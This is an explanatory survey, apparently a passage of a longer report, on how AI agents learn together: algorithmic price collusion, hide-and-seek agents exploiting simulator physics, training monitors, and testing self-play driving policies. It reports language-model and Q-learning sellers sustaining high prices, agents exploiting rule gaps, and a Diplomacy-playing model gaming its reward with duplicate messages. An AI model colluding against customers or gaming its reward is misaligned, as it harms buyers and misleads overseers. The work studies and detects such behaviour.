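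When both firms had a unit cost of 1, such choices led to a profit index of about 0.7 in one equilibrium and 0.5 in another after 10,000 rounds, or about three months at 15 minutes a round. When one firm's cost was 0.8, collusion did not last, because the cheaper firm did better by competing. Calvano and colleagues found an index of 0.76 with an even larger cost difference, but they gave both firms the same learning settings. Anyone reporting a result on continued learning therefore needs to state the number of rounds, the learning speed and who chose it.

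### Whether a better plan would pay

In the forced-cut test, the firm undercuts once and then returns to its old policy. A profit-seeking firm has no reason to stop at one cut. It could, for example, wait for its rival to raise its price again and then undercut it a second time.

With the partner's policy fixed, there are only 225 states, so a computer can find the best plan exactly. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did this for every agent and found that the best plan earned 17.5 percent more on average than the agent's own policy, and 93.7 percent more in one case. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best response, and both agents were doing so in only one pair. The partner's reaction makes a single clumsy price cut unprofitable, but it usually fails to deter a well-planned one, so it cannot be the whole reason that prices stay high.

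This appears to conflict with the original study. Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half of their sessions both firms played best responses at the prices they had settled on, and that the average shortfall was only 0.2 percent. They inferred that even a clever opponent could hardly exploit the trained algorithms. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check covered only single departures, after which the firm returns to its own policy, so both results can be true. In the 2020 article, Calvano and colleagues mention solving a system of linear equations, which fits this reading because a search over all plans is not a linear problem. But they also refer to best responses without that restriction. If they meant best responses among all plans, the two studies disagree.

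Different training could account for part of the gap. The audit stopped training after a fixed two million periods and reset the prices every 10,000. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best plan was 10.4 percent. That is smaller but still far above 0.2 percent, though five pairs are a small sample. Running the exact calculation on the policies from the original sessions would show how much of the gap comes from training.

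The agents miss such a profitable plan because they have almost stopped experimenting by the time their policies settle. In Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, random choices alone update each cell about 20 times on average, but mostly early in training, when the rival is also choosing at random. An agent therefore learns little about how its *trained* rival would react. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because the agents no longer try to undercut each other.

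Their account predicts that coordination will weaken if the same amount of experimenting has to cover more states. In this experiment, the index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.23 with 200. This fits their account, but it would also fit an explanation based on punishment, because a punishment scheme would be harder to learn with less experience of each state.

Luo and colleagues' results partly support both sides. They found no evidence of credible threats among their trained pairs, meaning punishments that the punisher would benefit from carrying out. But some of their Q-learning policies kept colluding even with a partner that played a best response. A firm that planned perfectly against those policies would still keep its prices high, so they are exceptions to the audit's average result.

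The audit covers one learning method, one demand formula and one discount factor, and all but one of its tests used the 15-price list. Tracing every state requires a finite list of states, so it won't work for a neural network that can charge any price. Forced price rises, scripted opponents and rematching are easier to apply to such a network.

### Neural networks, language models and petrol stations

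*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested soft actor-critic, a deep-learning method, in the same two-firm market. One neural network chooses the price, and a critic guides its training. After 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly prices, the profit index averaged about 0.3 over 100 runs. This is modest, since firms that priced at random would score about 0.4.

Frick forced one-period price cuts and found that 36 percent were unprofitable, which he takes as a sign of learned punishment in those cases. But 41 percent of the cuts were already unprofitable after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level and there was little collusion to defend, so an unprofitable cut may not be evidence of punishment. The audit also found this test too weak for Q-learning. Frick suggests rematching for future work, and an exact or trained best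 response would also be useful.

Language models also reach high prices, but without reinforcement learning in the market. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had them run four competing firms for 200 periods. In each period, a model received the last 20 rounds of prices, its own short notes and an instruction to maximise long-run profit. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four providers, with reasoning at its lowest setting, so the results may not hold for stronger models. With four firms, the equilibrium price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The table shows markets in which all four firms used the same model, with 20 runs each.

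| Model | Profit index | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |

Customers in the GPT market paid the highest prices of the four markets, but the profit index makes that market look the most competitive. Prices had risen so far above the monopoly level that many customers bought nothing and the firms' profits collapsed. An index based on sellers' profits can therefore fail to show harm to customers at all, so testers should report prices alongside it.

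Firms here also sustained high prices with little retaliation. After the first 30 periods, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini firms cut their own price in the next period 22 percent of the time, and Claude firms did so 18 percent of the time. The models' notes often mention cooperation or collusion, but Lee does not treat them as evidence of how the high prices arose, because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its price.

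The main field evidence is Assad and colleagues' study of German petrol stations. According to Frick's summary, average margins rose by almost a third over a couple of years where nearby competitors adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change significantly where only one station did. This fits the simulations in that the effect appears only when the algorithms face each other. Data on margins can't show why they rose, however. The algorithms could have learned to punish price cuts or stopped trying lower prices, or the cause could be something else that the stations' software had in common.

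### What a regulator can infer

Harm to customers is easier to establish than the reason prices are high. A regulator needs the prices that customers pay and an estimate of what they would pay under competition. In a simulation, the competitive price can be calculated from the formulas. In a real market, someone has to estimate costs and demand, and errors in those estimates make the finding less reliable. The finding doesn't depend on why prices are high, because customers who pay 1.775 are harmed equally whether the sellers punish undercutting or have stopped trying it.

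The mechanism matters legally because high prices generally count as illegal collusion only if there was an agreement between firms. Ordinary market data cannot reveal the mechanism, because they record only what one group of algorithms did at the prices they had settled on, not what they would have done otherwise. Calvano and colleagues point out that authorities could demand the algorithms themselves and test them in a simulated copy of the industry, which nobody can do with human managers. Besides forcing a price cut, authorities would need to force a price rise, compare the results with those of untrained policies, change the partners and search for the most profitable deviation. A simulation gap would remain, because customers and other sellers would not behave exactly as they do in the real market.

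The choice of remedy also depends on the mechanism. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) accepts that punishments sustain high prices and proposes to detect and dismantle them. If Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right, pairs of algorithms like theirs may have few such punishments to dismantle. Their results suggest disrupting the pairing instead, for example by introducing a new competitor or retraining. This works immediately on frozen policies but may have to be repeated if the algorithms keep learning.

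Calvano and colleagues disturbed the market repeatedly by having an extra firm enter and leave at random. The profit index fell from 0.85 to below 0.60, and the responses to price cuts became mild. They judged that this hindered collusion more than any other change they made to the market, but the outcome was still far from competitive. Requiring sellers to use different vendors is no more dependable. In Lee's experiment, a market with one firm per model had an average index of 0.02, but a market split between Gemini and Claude reached 0.92, higher than either model reached alone.

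## Hide-and-seek: strategies that appear late in training and exploit the simulator

Calvano and colleagues stopped training their pricing algorithms once the preferred prices had settled. But when competing agents keep learning, they may develop new strategies even after their behavior looks stable. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek. After about 110 million games, the agents seemed to have run out of new strategies. About 270 million games later, one team learned to ride on boxes.

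### The game and its rewards

One to three hiders and one to three seekers play in a simulated arena with randomly placed walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. An agent can move, grab a nearby object and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An agent sees other agents and objects only if they are in front of it and nothing blocks its view.

A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores, which gives the hiders time to prepare. In each later step, every hider earns 1 if all the hiders are out of sight and loses 1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite reward. Agents that stray too far outside the arena lose 10. None of these rewards depends directly on boxes or ramps.

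The agents learned by self-play. They all used the same network, but each acted on its own observations and memories, while a central critic received information about the whole arena during training. Baker told Benson in *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek* that training took five days, with about 4,000 games running at once. The agents played nearly 500 million games in total.

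### Six strategies in order

The table gives the approximate number of games after which each strategy appeared. The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, and the others come from Baker and colleagues. In a separate measurement, Baker and colleagues put the fourth strategy at 132 million games instead of 110 million.

| Games played | Team | New strategy |
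|---|---|---|
| From the start | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders | Build a fort from boxes and walls, and lock it |
| 100 million | Seekers | Push a ramp against the fort and jump in |
| 110 million | Hiders | Take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
| 380 million | Seekers | Ride a box to the fort and jump in |
| 458 million | Hiders | Lock all the spare boxes before building |

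Each strategy changed what the other team could gain by learning. Seekers had little use for a ramp until there were forts to climb into. Once seekers could climb in, hiders had a reason to move the ramps. Locking the ramps far away stopped seekers from bringing a ramp to the fort, but they could still drag a box to a locked ramp. A seeker could then climb the ramp, step onto the box, grab it and move across the arena on top of it, which the researchers called box surfing.

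The early steps of this sequence earn no reward by themselves, which may be why the seekers took so long to find it. The hiders' defence was incomplete. Teams of two locked 25 percent more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36 percent more, but small teams often ran out of time. Baker and colleagues think this is why the hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered the defence.

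### What the designers did not anticipate

The first four strategies did not surprise Baker and colleagues, according to Quanta Magazine. The researchers had expected the fourth to be the last. They now think the game is unlikely to produce more than six, but their earlier forecast was wrong.

Two rules together let agents box surf, which means driving the box they are standing on. The designers' movement rule let agents apply a force to themselves whether or not they were touching the ground, and another rule attached an agent to any object it grabbed. Neither rule looks dangerous alone, and box surfing did not require an error in MuJoCo, the physics engine that simulated the arena.

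Other tricks did exploit the physics. Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists several from OpenAI's announcement. Hiders exploited the way the engine handled contact between objects to remove ramps from the arena, and seekers learned to launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. In rare cases, hiders took a box and kept running out of the arena, which did not exploit the physics but was possible because the designers had not yet penalised leaving.

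In one variant of the game, three hiders had to protect food from two seekers, and the hiders' reward was the negative of whatever the seekers earned by eating it. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. The hiders instead found a more worrying strategy, using the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes.

In this variant, hiders lost points for going near the arena's walls, but only after the preparation phase. When the experimenters extended the penalty to the whole game, the hiders stayed near the centre and used a long box to push the seekers into the corner. Learning this took about twice as much experience, but the penalty had not removed the incentive for it.

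### Which behaviours would carry over to the world

A tester can judge whether a behaviour would work outside the simulator by listing the simulator features it relies on and checking which of them exist in the real world. Climbing a ramp requires little more than a slope that bears the agent's weight. Trapping the seekers requires that they can be moved and can't resist, which could also be true of a switched-off robot. Box surfing requires the agent to propel itself without pushing against anything. A wheeled robot standing on a crate can't drag the crate along by pulling at it, although a robot with a propeller might be able to.

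The fort relies only partly on the simulator's rules. Real boxes also block the view, but they rarely have a lock that only one team can open, so a real seeker might pull the fort apart.

A tester could check such judgements by changing one rule and replaying the frozen policies. If agents could push themselves only while touching the floor, box surfing should fail and forts should still work. Retraining under the corrected rule would then show whether the seekers find another way in.

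Failures that depend on a simulator flaw still matter to a tester because they show that this kind of training can find and exploit gaps in the rules, and a different simulator will have different gaps. They also affect what the other agents learn. The hiders spent preparation time locking boxes against an attack that would be impossible in most real settings, and the seekers had less reason to look for an attack that would work in those settings. Correcting the physics would not close the whole gap between simulation and reality, since a traffic simulator, for instance, can also misrepresent how other drivers behave.

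### Why a test covers only one checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of the agents saved at one point in training. Suppose testers had taken the hiders from the checkpoint at 300 million games and run 1,000 games in which the hiders had time to lock both ramps, and no seeker had entered a fort. The result would have been good evidence about those hiders against the seekers of that time, but not against box-surfing seekers, which did not yet exist.

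Adding old opponents to the test would not have helped, because no earlier seeker could surf either. It could only have shown whether the hiders had forgotten how to counter an earlier strategy. Changing the arena would also not have been enough. Baker and colleagues found that trained agents coped with up to six hiders and four ramps, more than they had met in training, and the hiders' reward fell only gradually. But the seekers in those games had the same training and used no new strategy.

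Wang and colleagues' work on Go suggests that a better test would be to freeze the hiders and train new seekers against them. This might have revealed box surfing sooner than ordinary training did, because the hiders would not have kept adapting. But ordinary training took about 270 million games to get from the ramp defence to box surfing, so a tester who ran a tenth as many could easily have stopped too soon.

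Small trial runs can also miss later strategies. Each training update used a batch of 64,000 short sequences of play. With batches of 8,000 or 16,000, the agents never reached the ramp defence in the allotted number of games. The agents also never progressed beyond using ramps when the critic could see only what the agent saw. One hider and one seeker in an arena without walls went through only two stages, with hiders carrying boxes as shields in some versions. A developer who tested a scaled-down version first would not have seen the attack or any warning of it.

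If any of the agents keep learning after deployment, each update can create an opponent that the earlier test did not include.

### Measuring progress with other tasks

Rewards are a poor measure of what the agents are learning. One team's gain is the other's loss, so if both teams improve equally, their rewards may not change. Ratings based on wins against earlier versions can show improvement but, according to OpenAI's account of the project, not whether it comes from a new strategy or a better-executed old one. Statistics on how far objects move can help if researchers collect the right ones, but box surfing caused only a slight rise in box movement.

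Baker and colleagues therefore gave the agents five new tasks to perform alone. They trained three networks on each task and compared them: the hide-and-seek network, one with no earlier training, and one that had learned by exploring, with rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Result of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Predict how many of six boxes went behind each wall | Slightly worse than exploration |
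| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it must discover | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Enclose a cylinder with boxes | Same final score as no earlier training, but slower to learn |

In the shelter test, agents that regularly built forts around themselves gained nothing from this experience when they had to build one around a cylinder. Baker and colleagues suspect that the network stores its skills in a tangled form that is hard to reuse. A low score on a separate test is therefore weak evidence that an agent lacks the skill in its training environment.

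They also tested agents from each of the six stages. Performance on the lock-and-return task improved steadily, and agents from the last stage did 20 percent better than those from the first. First-stage agents were extremely good at counting, but later ones lost the ability. Scores on the two building tasks had little to do with the stage, and agents from before any tool use did about as well as later ones. Someone who followed only the building scores would not have noticed when the agents started using tools.

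### Detecting new behaviour during training

Researchers have recently looked for changes during training or afterwards in its records. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) built a detector that monitors the team's return. It smooths the returns, measures how sharply they have been changing and raises an alarm when recent values differ statistically from those just before. They tested it on two agents, one of which tells the other which landmark to approach. They changed either the reward or the landmarks' colours halfway through 40,000 episodes, and did three training runs for each change.

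| Detector | Change made | Average delay in episodes | False alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Reward | 251 | 10.7 |
| Full method | Colours | 262 | 8.3 |
| Smoothing only | Reward | 104 | 298.3 |
| Smoothing only | Colours | 52 | 300.3 |
| Raw returns | Reward | 18,424 (one run in three) | 0 |
| Raw returns | Colours | 4,178 (one run in three) | 0.3 |

The smoothing-only detector's apparent lead in speed is misleading, because it raised a false alarm about every 67 episodes and would have gone off soon after the change anyway. The full method did better than chance, but its false-alarm rate would produce around 50,000 false alarms in 100 million games, so it would need retuning for training on the scale of hide-and-seek. The experimenters also imposed both changes from outside, whereas a strategy that the agents discover themselves may barely alter the return,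 as Baker and colleagues noticed.

Any such detector needs a baseline for normal behaviour. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) argues that a fixed baseline is useless for generative agents, such as language-model agents that adapt to each other over a long run, because they drift even when nothing is wrong. It proposes a baseline that is updated as their behaviour changes. However, a harmful change could go unnoticed if it is slow enough to become part of the baseline.

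An alarm also doesn't identify the cause of a new behaviour. *LLM-ALSO* (2026), a method for adjusting rewards during training, starts several branches from the same checkpoint and leaves the settings of one unchanged. It compares the branches to improve performance, but testers could use the same design to see whether a new behaviour came from a change in the settings or would have appeared anyway.

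Other researchers examine the agents' behavior instead of their rewards. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a language model as it learned Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation and conquest. They ran records of its games through a second language model and used a sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, to break that model's internal activity into features that people can often name. They then looked for features that became more or less common during the first model's training.

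The search found that the model was gaming the reward. The model earned 0.02 points for each message it sent during certain phases, and it learned to send duplicates. It also began writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. Someone checking only the rewards would have had no reason to look at the diary.

Yan and colleagues also compared a successful training run with one that stopped improving. The features distinguished the two runs from the sixth training step, while the rewards diverged only at the ninth. Most of the early signal came from one feature, which tracked whether the model correctly used the command for ending a phase. The result is promising, but the researchers compared only two runs, and they did so after training, when they already knew which one had failed. They left live monitoring for future work.

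In a study with 32 volunteers, some descriptions of how the model had changed helped people tell early excerpts from late ones, raising their accuracy by up to 52 percentage points, but another description lowered it by 28 points.

Video may reveal strategies that are still incomplete. In *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs*, Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026) used a model to analyse video of agents playing the combat game StarCraft and choose their next training task. In one example, a team that had lost every game gained a clear advantage in numbers but then wasted it. The model kept the team on the same task, and its win rate rose to about 80 percent. A similar model might have detected a seeker climbing onto a box before the seeker had learned to reach the fort. The model would still have needed to identify the climb as the start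 of an attack, and Pantè and colleagues tested theirs only on choosing tasks.

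## Self-play driving: from simulated traffic to claims about real roads

The hide-and-seek agents exploited movement rules that no real arena has. A driving simulator has to represent both the physics and the behaviour of other road users correctly, and the behaviour is harder to specify. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy at Apple without any recordings of human driving. The agents drove 1.6 billion km in a simulator called GIGAFLOW, and in a later test they averaged 3 million km between incidents. All the study's driving results, including these distances, come from simulation. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues accept that nobody can make claims about such policies in the physical world until they have been transferred to real vehicles.

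### One network for all the traffic

GIGAFLOW simulates 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. They travel to random destinations on 128 variants of eight synthetic maps, made by stretching, flipping and reflecting the originals. One small neural network controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian. Each agent observes the road, the traffic lights and the position, size and velocity of nearby agents, but not where those agents are going. A full training run simulates 9,500 years of driving and takes less than ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

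Agents earn reward for reaching their destinations and lose it for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and harsh acceleration. Each agent gets random weights for most of these terms. An agent with a collision weight near zero drives aggressively, and a very few agents drive against the traffic. Each agent receives its own weights as an input but not those of other agents, so it has to cope with drivers whose style it does not know. The researchers also make up to 5 percent of agents occasionally blind to other vehicles, and up to 10 percent brake sharply at arbitrary moments. All the drivers are copies of one policy, but they vary much more than the copies in ordinary self-play.

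The reflected maps also help with the clash between left-keeping and right-keeping cars. Reflecting a map with right-hand traffic produces one with left-hand traffic. The map sets the convention, as a traffic law would, and agents observe the direction of each lane, so they can learn to infer the correct side instead of always keeping to the same one.

### Benchmarks with few human reactions

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy on three public benchmarks without training it on any of them. All scores are out of 100. The Waymax score is their own measure, which combines progress, collisions and road departures. The earlier result in the Waymax row is an upper limit.

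| Benchmark | How the other cars move | GIGAFLOW | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | Fixed rules and staged events | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | Lane centre lines, with speed set by a formula | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | Recorded human paths, with speed set by a formula | 99.16 | 94.3 |

The nuPlan and Waymax scenarios start from recordings of real traffic, but once a scenario starts, the Intelligent Driver Model sets the other cars' speeds. This formula accelerates a car towards its preferred speed unless something is close ahead. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe the scenarios as tests among human drivers, but the results don't show that the policy can cope with people who react to it. They do show that it can cope with real road layouts and with drivers unlike its own copies.

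On Waymax the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed them all and attributed five to the policy, 55.6 percent to unavoidable behaviour by the formula-driven cars, such as swerving into the tested car, and 41.7 percent to scenarios that began with cars already colliding. They published videos of the collisions, so others can check these judgements. The judgements matter because the collision rate is 37 times as high if all 187 collisions count.

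### Three million kilometres among cautious copies

The figure of 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, comes from a separate test in GIGAFLOW itself. The researchers put 50 agents in each world and gave them all the same cautious reward weights. They removed the random variation in how vehicles respond to the controls, used ordinary traffic-light timings and let the agents make decisions about 15 times a second instead of about three. They also made each vehicle appear slightly larger to the agent driving it, which adds a safety margin. They counted any collision or departure from the road as an incident.

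For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for American drivers, and one crash per 24,800 km from a study in San Francisco. These rates differ by a factor of 33 because they cover different places and define a crash differently. Neither rate measures how often people crash when driving in GIGAFLOW.

In Melting Pot's terms, this is a universalization test because copies of one policy fill every slot. It shows that many of these agents can share a road for a very long time. A manufacturer would also need to know how one cautious agent fares among careless ones. GIGAFLOW already contains the aggressive, inattentive and suddenly braking drivers needed to test this, and the rate among them could be quite different.

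At such low failure rates, simulator errors also cause a large share of the failures. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that most of the remaining departures from the road happened at thin gaps in the map files, some less than a millimetre wide. They repeatedly watched videos of incidents, fixed the errors and retrained. This work was necessary, but it dealt with errors that produce false incidents. Watching videos of incidents would miss an error that hides a real danger, because the simulator would show no incident.

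### An attempt to use the method in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar method, aiming eventually to drive a real car in Tartu, Estonia. They trained on a detailed map of the city, with networks about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and far less driving experience. Their two policies scored between 17 and 30 on the three sets of CARLA routes, where GIGAFLOW scored between 92 and 99. Because of the differences in size and training, these lower scores don't refute the GIGAFLOW result, but the causes of the failures are informative.

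Sisask and colleagues reviewed 110 red-light violations in CARLA and estimated that 84 percent occurred because CARLA applies a different rule from their own simulator. Their simulator penalised a car for touching the stop line while the light was red. CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but has not fully entered the intersection when the light turns red. In the other 16 percent, the car had learned to avoid the penalty by driving around the stop line in the oncoming lane. Early policies also took bends at impossible speeds until the team limited tyre grip, and they made no real progress in CARLA until training included random variation in steering and acceleration.

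In 63 encounters, a car on a main road met one on a side road with a give-way line, and they would have collided if neither had changed speed. The same policy drove both cars. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 percent of the encounters. Hiding the lines from the agents changed who yielded in only one encounter, so they evidently had some other way of deciding who went first. This convention scores perfectly on a crash count, but a human driver on the main road would expect priority and might not brake.

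Sisask and colleagues also conclude that their policies rely too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation. In CARLA, their car sometimes pulled out to overtake when another was approaching. Both cars braked in time, but then neither moved to clear the road. The car stopped for 39 percent of pedestrians waiting at a crosswalk and drove across in front of 15 percent of those already walking. The team judges the policies unfit for real roads at present.

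### How many clean miles a claim needs

Suppose that each trial fails independently with probability $p$. The probability of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

In a report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths. The death rate for American drivers was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Setting $3/n$ equal to $1.09/100{,}000{,}000$ gives $n \approx 275$ million. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports this number of failure-free miles from their analysis. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

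A car with half the human death rate would probably fail this test, since it would have a 78 percent chance of at least one death within 275 million miles. After one death, the distance needed to support the same claim rises to about 435 million miles.

Fleets are now reaching such distances. NetChoice's *The Safest Driver on the Road Isn’t Human*, a page from a trade group, puts Waymo's total at 220.6 million miles without a human driver. But the $3/n$ rule applies to that total only if there were no deaths and the miles are comparable. Miles driven with older software or in easier cities may be weak evidence of how safe today's cars are in a new city. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) notes that a software change can require new evidence.

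The rule also shows how little evidence a benchmark provides about rare crashes. Each Waymax scenario covers less than 100 metres, so all 44,097 together cover less than about 4,400 km. Even a result with no collisions would have supported only a claim of fewer than one collision per roughly 1,500 km.

Simulation removes the shortage of test miles. At its training speed, GIGAFLOW can cover 275 million miles in about two and a half days for roughly $2,200. A run of that length without failures would tightly bound the failure rate in GIGAFLOW, but it would not narrow the gap between simulation and real roads.

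### Making rare crashes common

Detailed simulators are much slower than GIGAFLOW, and tests with a physical car are slower still. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by making dangerous events more common and then correcting for their increased frequency. For example, if another driver cuts in dangerously in one run per million, and this always causes a crash, the tester can make it happen in one run per hundred. Each crash then counts as 1/10,000 of a crash, because the event happens 10,000 times too often.

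| | Ordinary sampling | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event in each run | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Number of runs | 10,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected crashes | 10 | 10 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 1/10,000 |
| Estimated crash rate | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Both estimates rest on ten crashes and are about equally precise, but the second takes 10,000 times fewer runs. In real traffic the danger builds up over many small decisions by other drivers, so the weight is a product with one factor for each step:

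$$P(\text{crash}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}_i \prod_{k} \frac{P(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)}.$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_i$ is 1 if run $i$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. $P(u_k \mid s_k)$ is the probability that ordinary drivers make the manoeuvres $u_k$ in situation $s_k$, and $q$ is the probability of those manoeuvres in the test traffic. The test traffic must be able to produce every crash that ordinary traffic can, or the estimate will omit some crashes.

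Choosing a good $q$ by hand is very hard when many cars interact. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to choose $q$. Most background cars drive normally throughout. At critical moments, the network sets the probability that the most dangerous nearby car makes a hostile move, such as cutting in. The network learned only from moments when other cars' actions could affect the risk of a crash, which meant dropping more than 99 percent of the time steps.

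A learned tester can underestimate the crash rate when it trains on traffic that it controls. Feng and colleagues saw this with their network. To make the estimates more precise, they penalized the network for each crash, more heavily when the crash carried more weight, and gave it zero reward for every run without one. They explain that a network trained on its own traffic never discovers the crashes it fails to sample, and may even learn to avoid those that are hard to evaluate. They therefore collected the training data with a fixed rule that tried the hostile move 1 percent of the time.

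On a simulated two-lane highway, ordinary sampling needed 190 million runs of 400 metres to estimate the crash rate to within 30 percent. Testing with the learned traffic needed about 91,000, some 2,100 times fewer. The learned traffic caused a crash in about one run in 300, compared with one in 6 million in ordinary traffic. After weighting, the two rates agreed within the precision of the test. The rates for each type of crash and the distributions of crash severity and near misses also agreed. At a simulated German roundabout, the learned traffic cut the number of runs from 8.9 million to about 3,800.

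Feng and colleagues then drove a real Lincoln with open-source driving software around two test tracks in Michigan, surrounded by virtual cars. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, where they estimate that ordinary sampling would have taken more than 20 million. The tests included a real vehicle's steering and braking, but the car received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, so the tests did not cover mistakes in detecting traffic. The team also used simplified models of the other drivers to save time.

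### An error that more runs cannot remove

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that they have the same expected value as estimates from ordinary sampling in simulated natural traffic, which they built from large recordings of American drivers. Their experiments support this claim well. But comparing two sampling methods cannot show whether the simulated traffic matches traffic on real roads.

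Errors in the model of natural driving enter the estimate through the weights. In the example above, the tester used one in a million as the natural rate of dangerous cutting in. If real drivers do it five times in a million, each crash should have counted as 5/10,000, and the estimate is five times too low. Ten times as many runs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. Errors can also multiply from step to step. If a crash takes three successive moves, and each is twice as likely in reality as in the model, the estimate for that crash is eight times too low. If the model assigns zero probability to a move, the move has a weight of zero, so the crashes it causes never count, however often they occur in the test traffic.

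Ordinary sampling has the same problem, since it draws from the same model. The problem is serious for crashes, which depend on the rarest behaviour, because recordings capture that behaviour least. Some traffic models leave such behaviour out on purpose. Feng and colleagues replaced the default drivers in SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator, because SUMO's designers had made them crash-free.

### Scoring the realism of simulated road users

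The usual test of such models is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), which defines realism as matching the full distribution of human behaviour, so a model that always simulates the average driver is unrealistic. Each model gets about one second of recorded traffic and must continue it. According to *UniMM* (2025), the standard is 32 continuations of eight seconds each.

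The scoring compares these continuations with what the recorded people did next. Suppose a recorded driver slowed to 20 km/h. A model scores well on speed if many of its 32 continuations have that driver at about 20 km/h, and badly if they all have the driver at 50 km/h. Similar comparisons cover acceleration, turning, distance to other objects, time to collision, collisions and departures from the road. A weighted average of the results gives a score between 0 and 1, with collisions and road departures typically counting double, as *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) explains.

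Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report these scores under the 2023 rules. The first two rows and the last two come from different parts of the dataset.

| Traffic | Overall | Speed | Collisions | Road departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded people | 0.722 | 0.561 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Best model in their comparison | 0.659 | 0.429 | 0.959 | 0.935 |
| GIGAFLOW | 0.619 | 0.261 | 0.947 | 0.910 |
| Agents that never move | 0.501 | 0.041 | 0.947 | 0.858 |

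GIGAFLOW's score of 0.619 is impressive for a policy trained without human data, and it beats several models that used such data. But agents that never move score 0.501, so GIGAFLOW closes only a little more than half the gap between motionless traffic and recorded people. Motionless agents even match it on collisions, because most recorded road users had no collisions during those eight seconds. The policy also didn't control the pedestrians, who followed a simple rule.

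Small technical choices affect the score too. Adding slight random noise to every position, to imitate errors in the recordings, raised GIGAFLOW's result by two points on a 100-point scale. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) gives SUMO's rule-based traffic 0.653 on the 2024 version, but the scoring rules have changed over time, so this result doesn't show that SUMO's traffic is more realistic than GIGAFLOW's.

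The score's main weakness as a safety test is that it reflects only eight seconds of mostly uneventful traffic. A model could simulate dangerous cut-ins half as often as they occur in real traffic and lose almost no points, although the estimated crash rate might also be halved. The collision measure cannot make up for this. The benchmark counts about 30 percent of recorded pedestrians as colliding, presumably because the boxes drawn around people overlap when they walk close together. A model gets full marks by reproducing those overlaps.

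### When road users react to the tested car

Replaying a recording is the simplest way to get realistic traffic, but the traffic stops being realistic as soon as the tested car behaves differently from the recorded one. If the tested car brakes earlier, the replayed car behind it keeps going and hits it, whereas a human driver would probably have slowed down. Montali and colleagues therefore require simulated road users to respond to whatever the tested car does.

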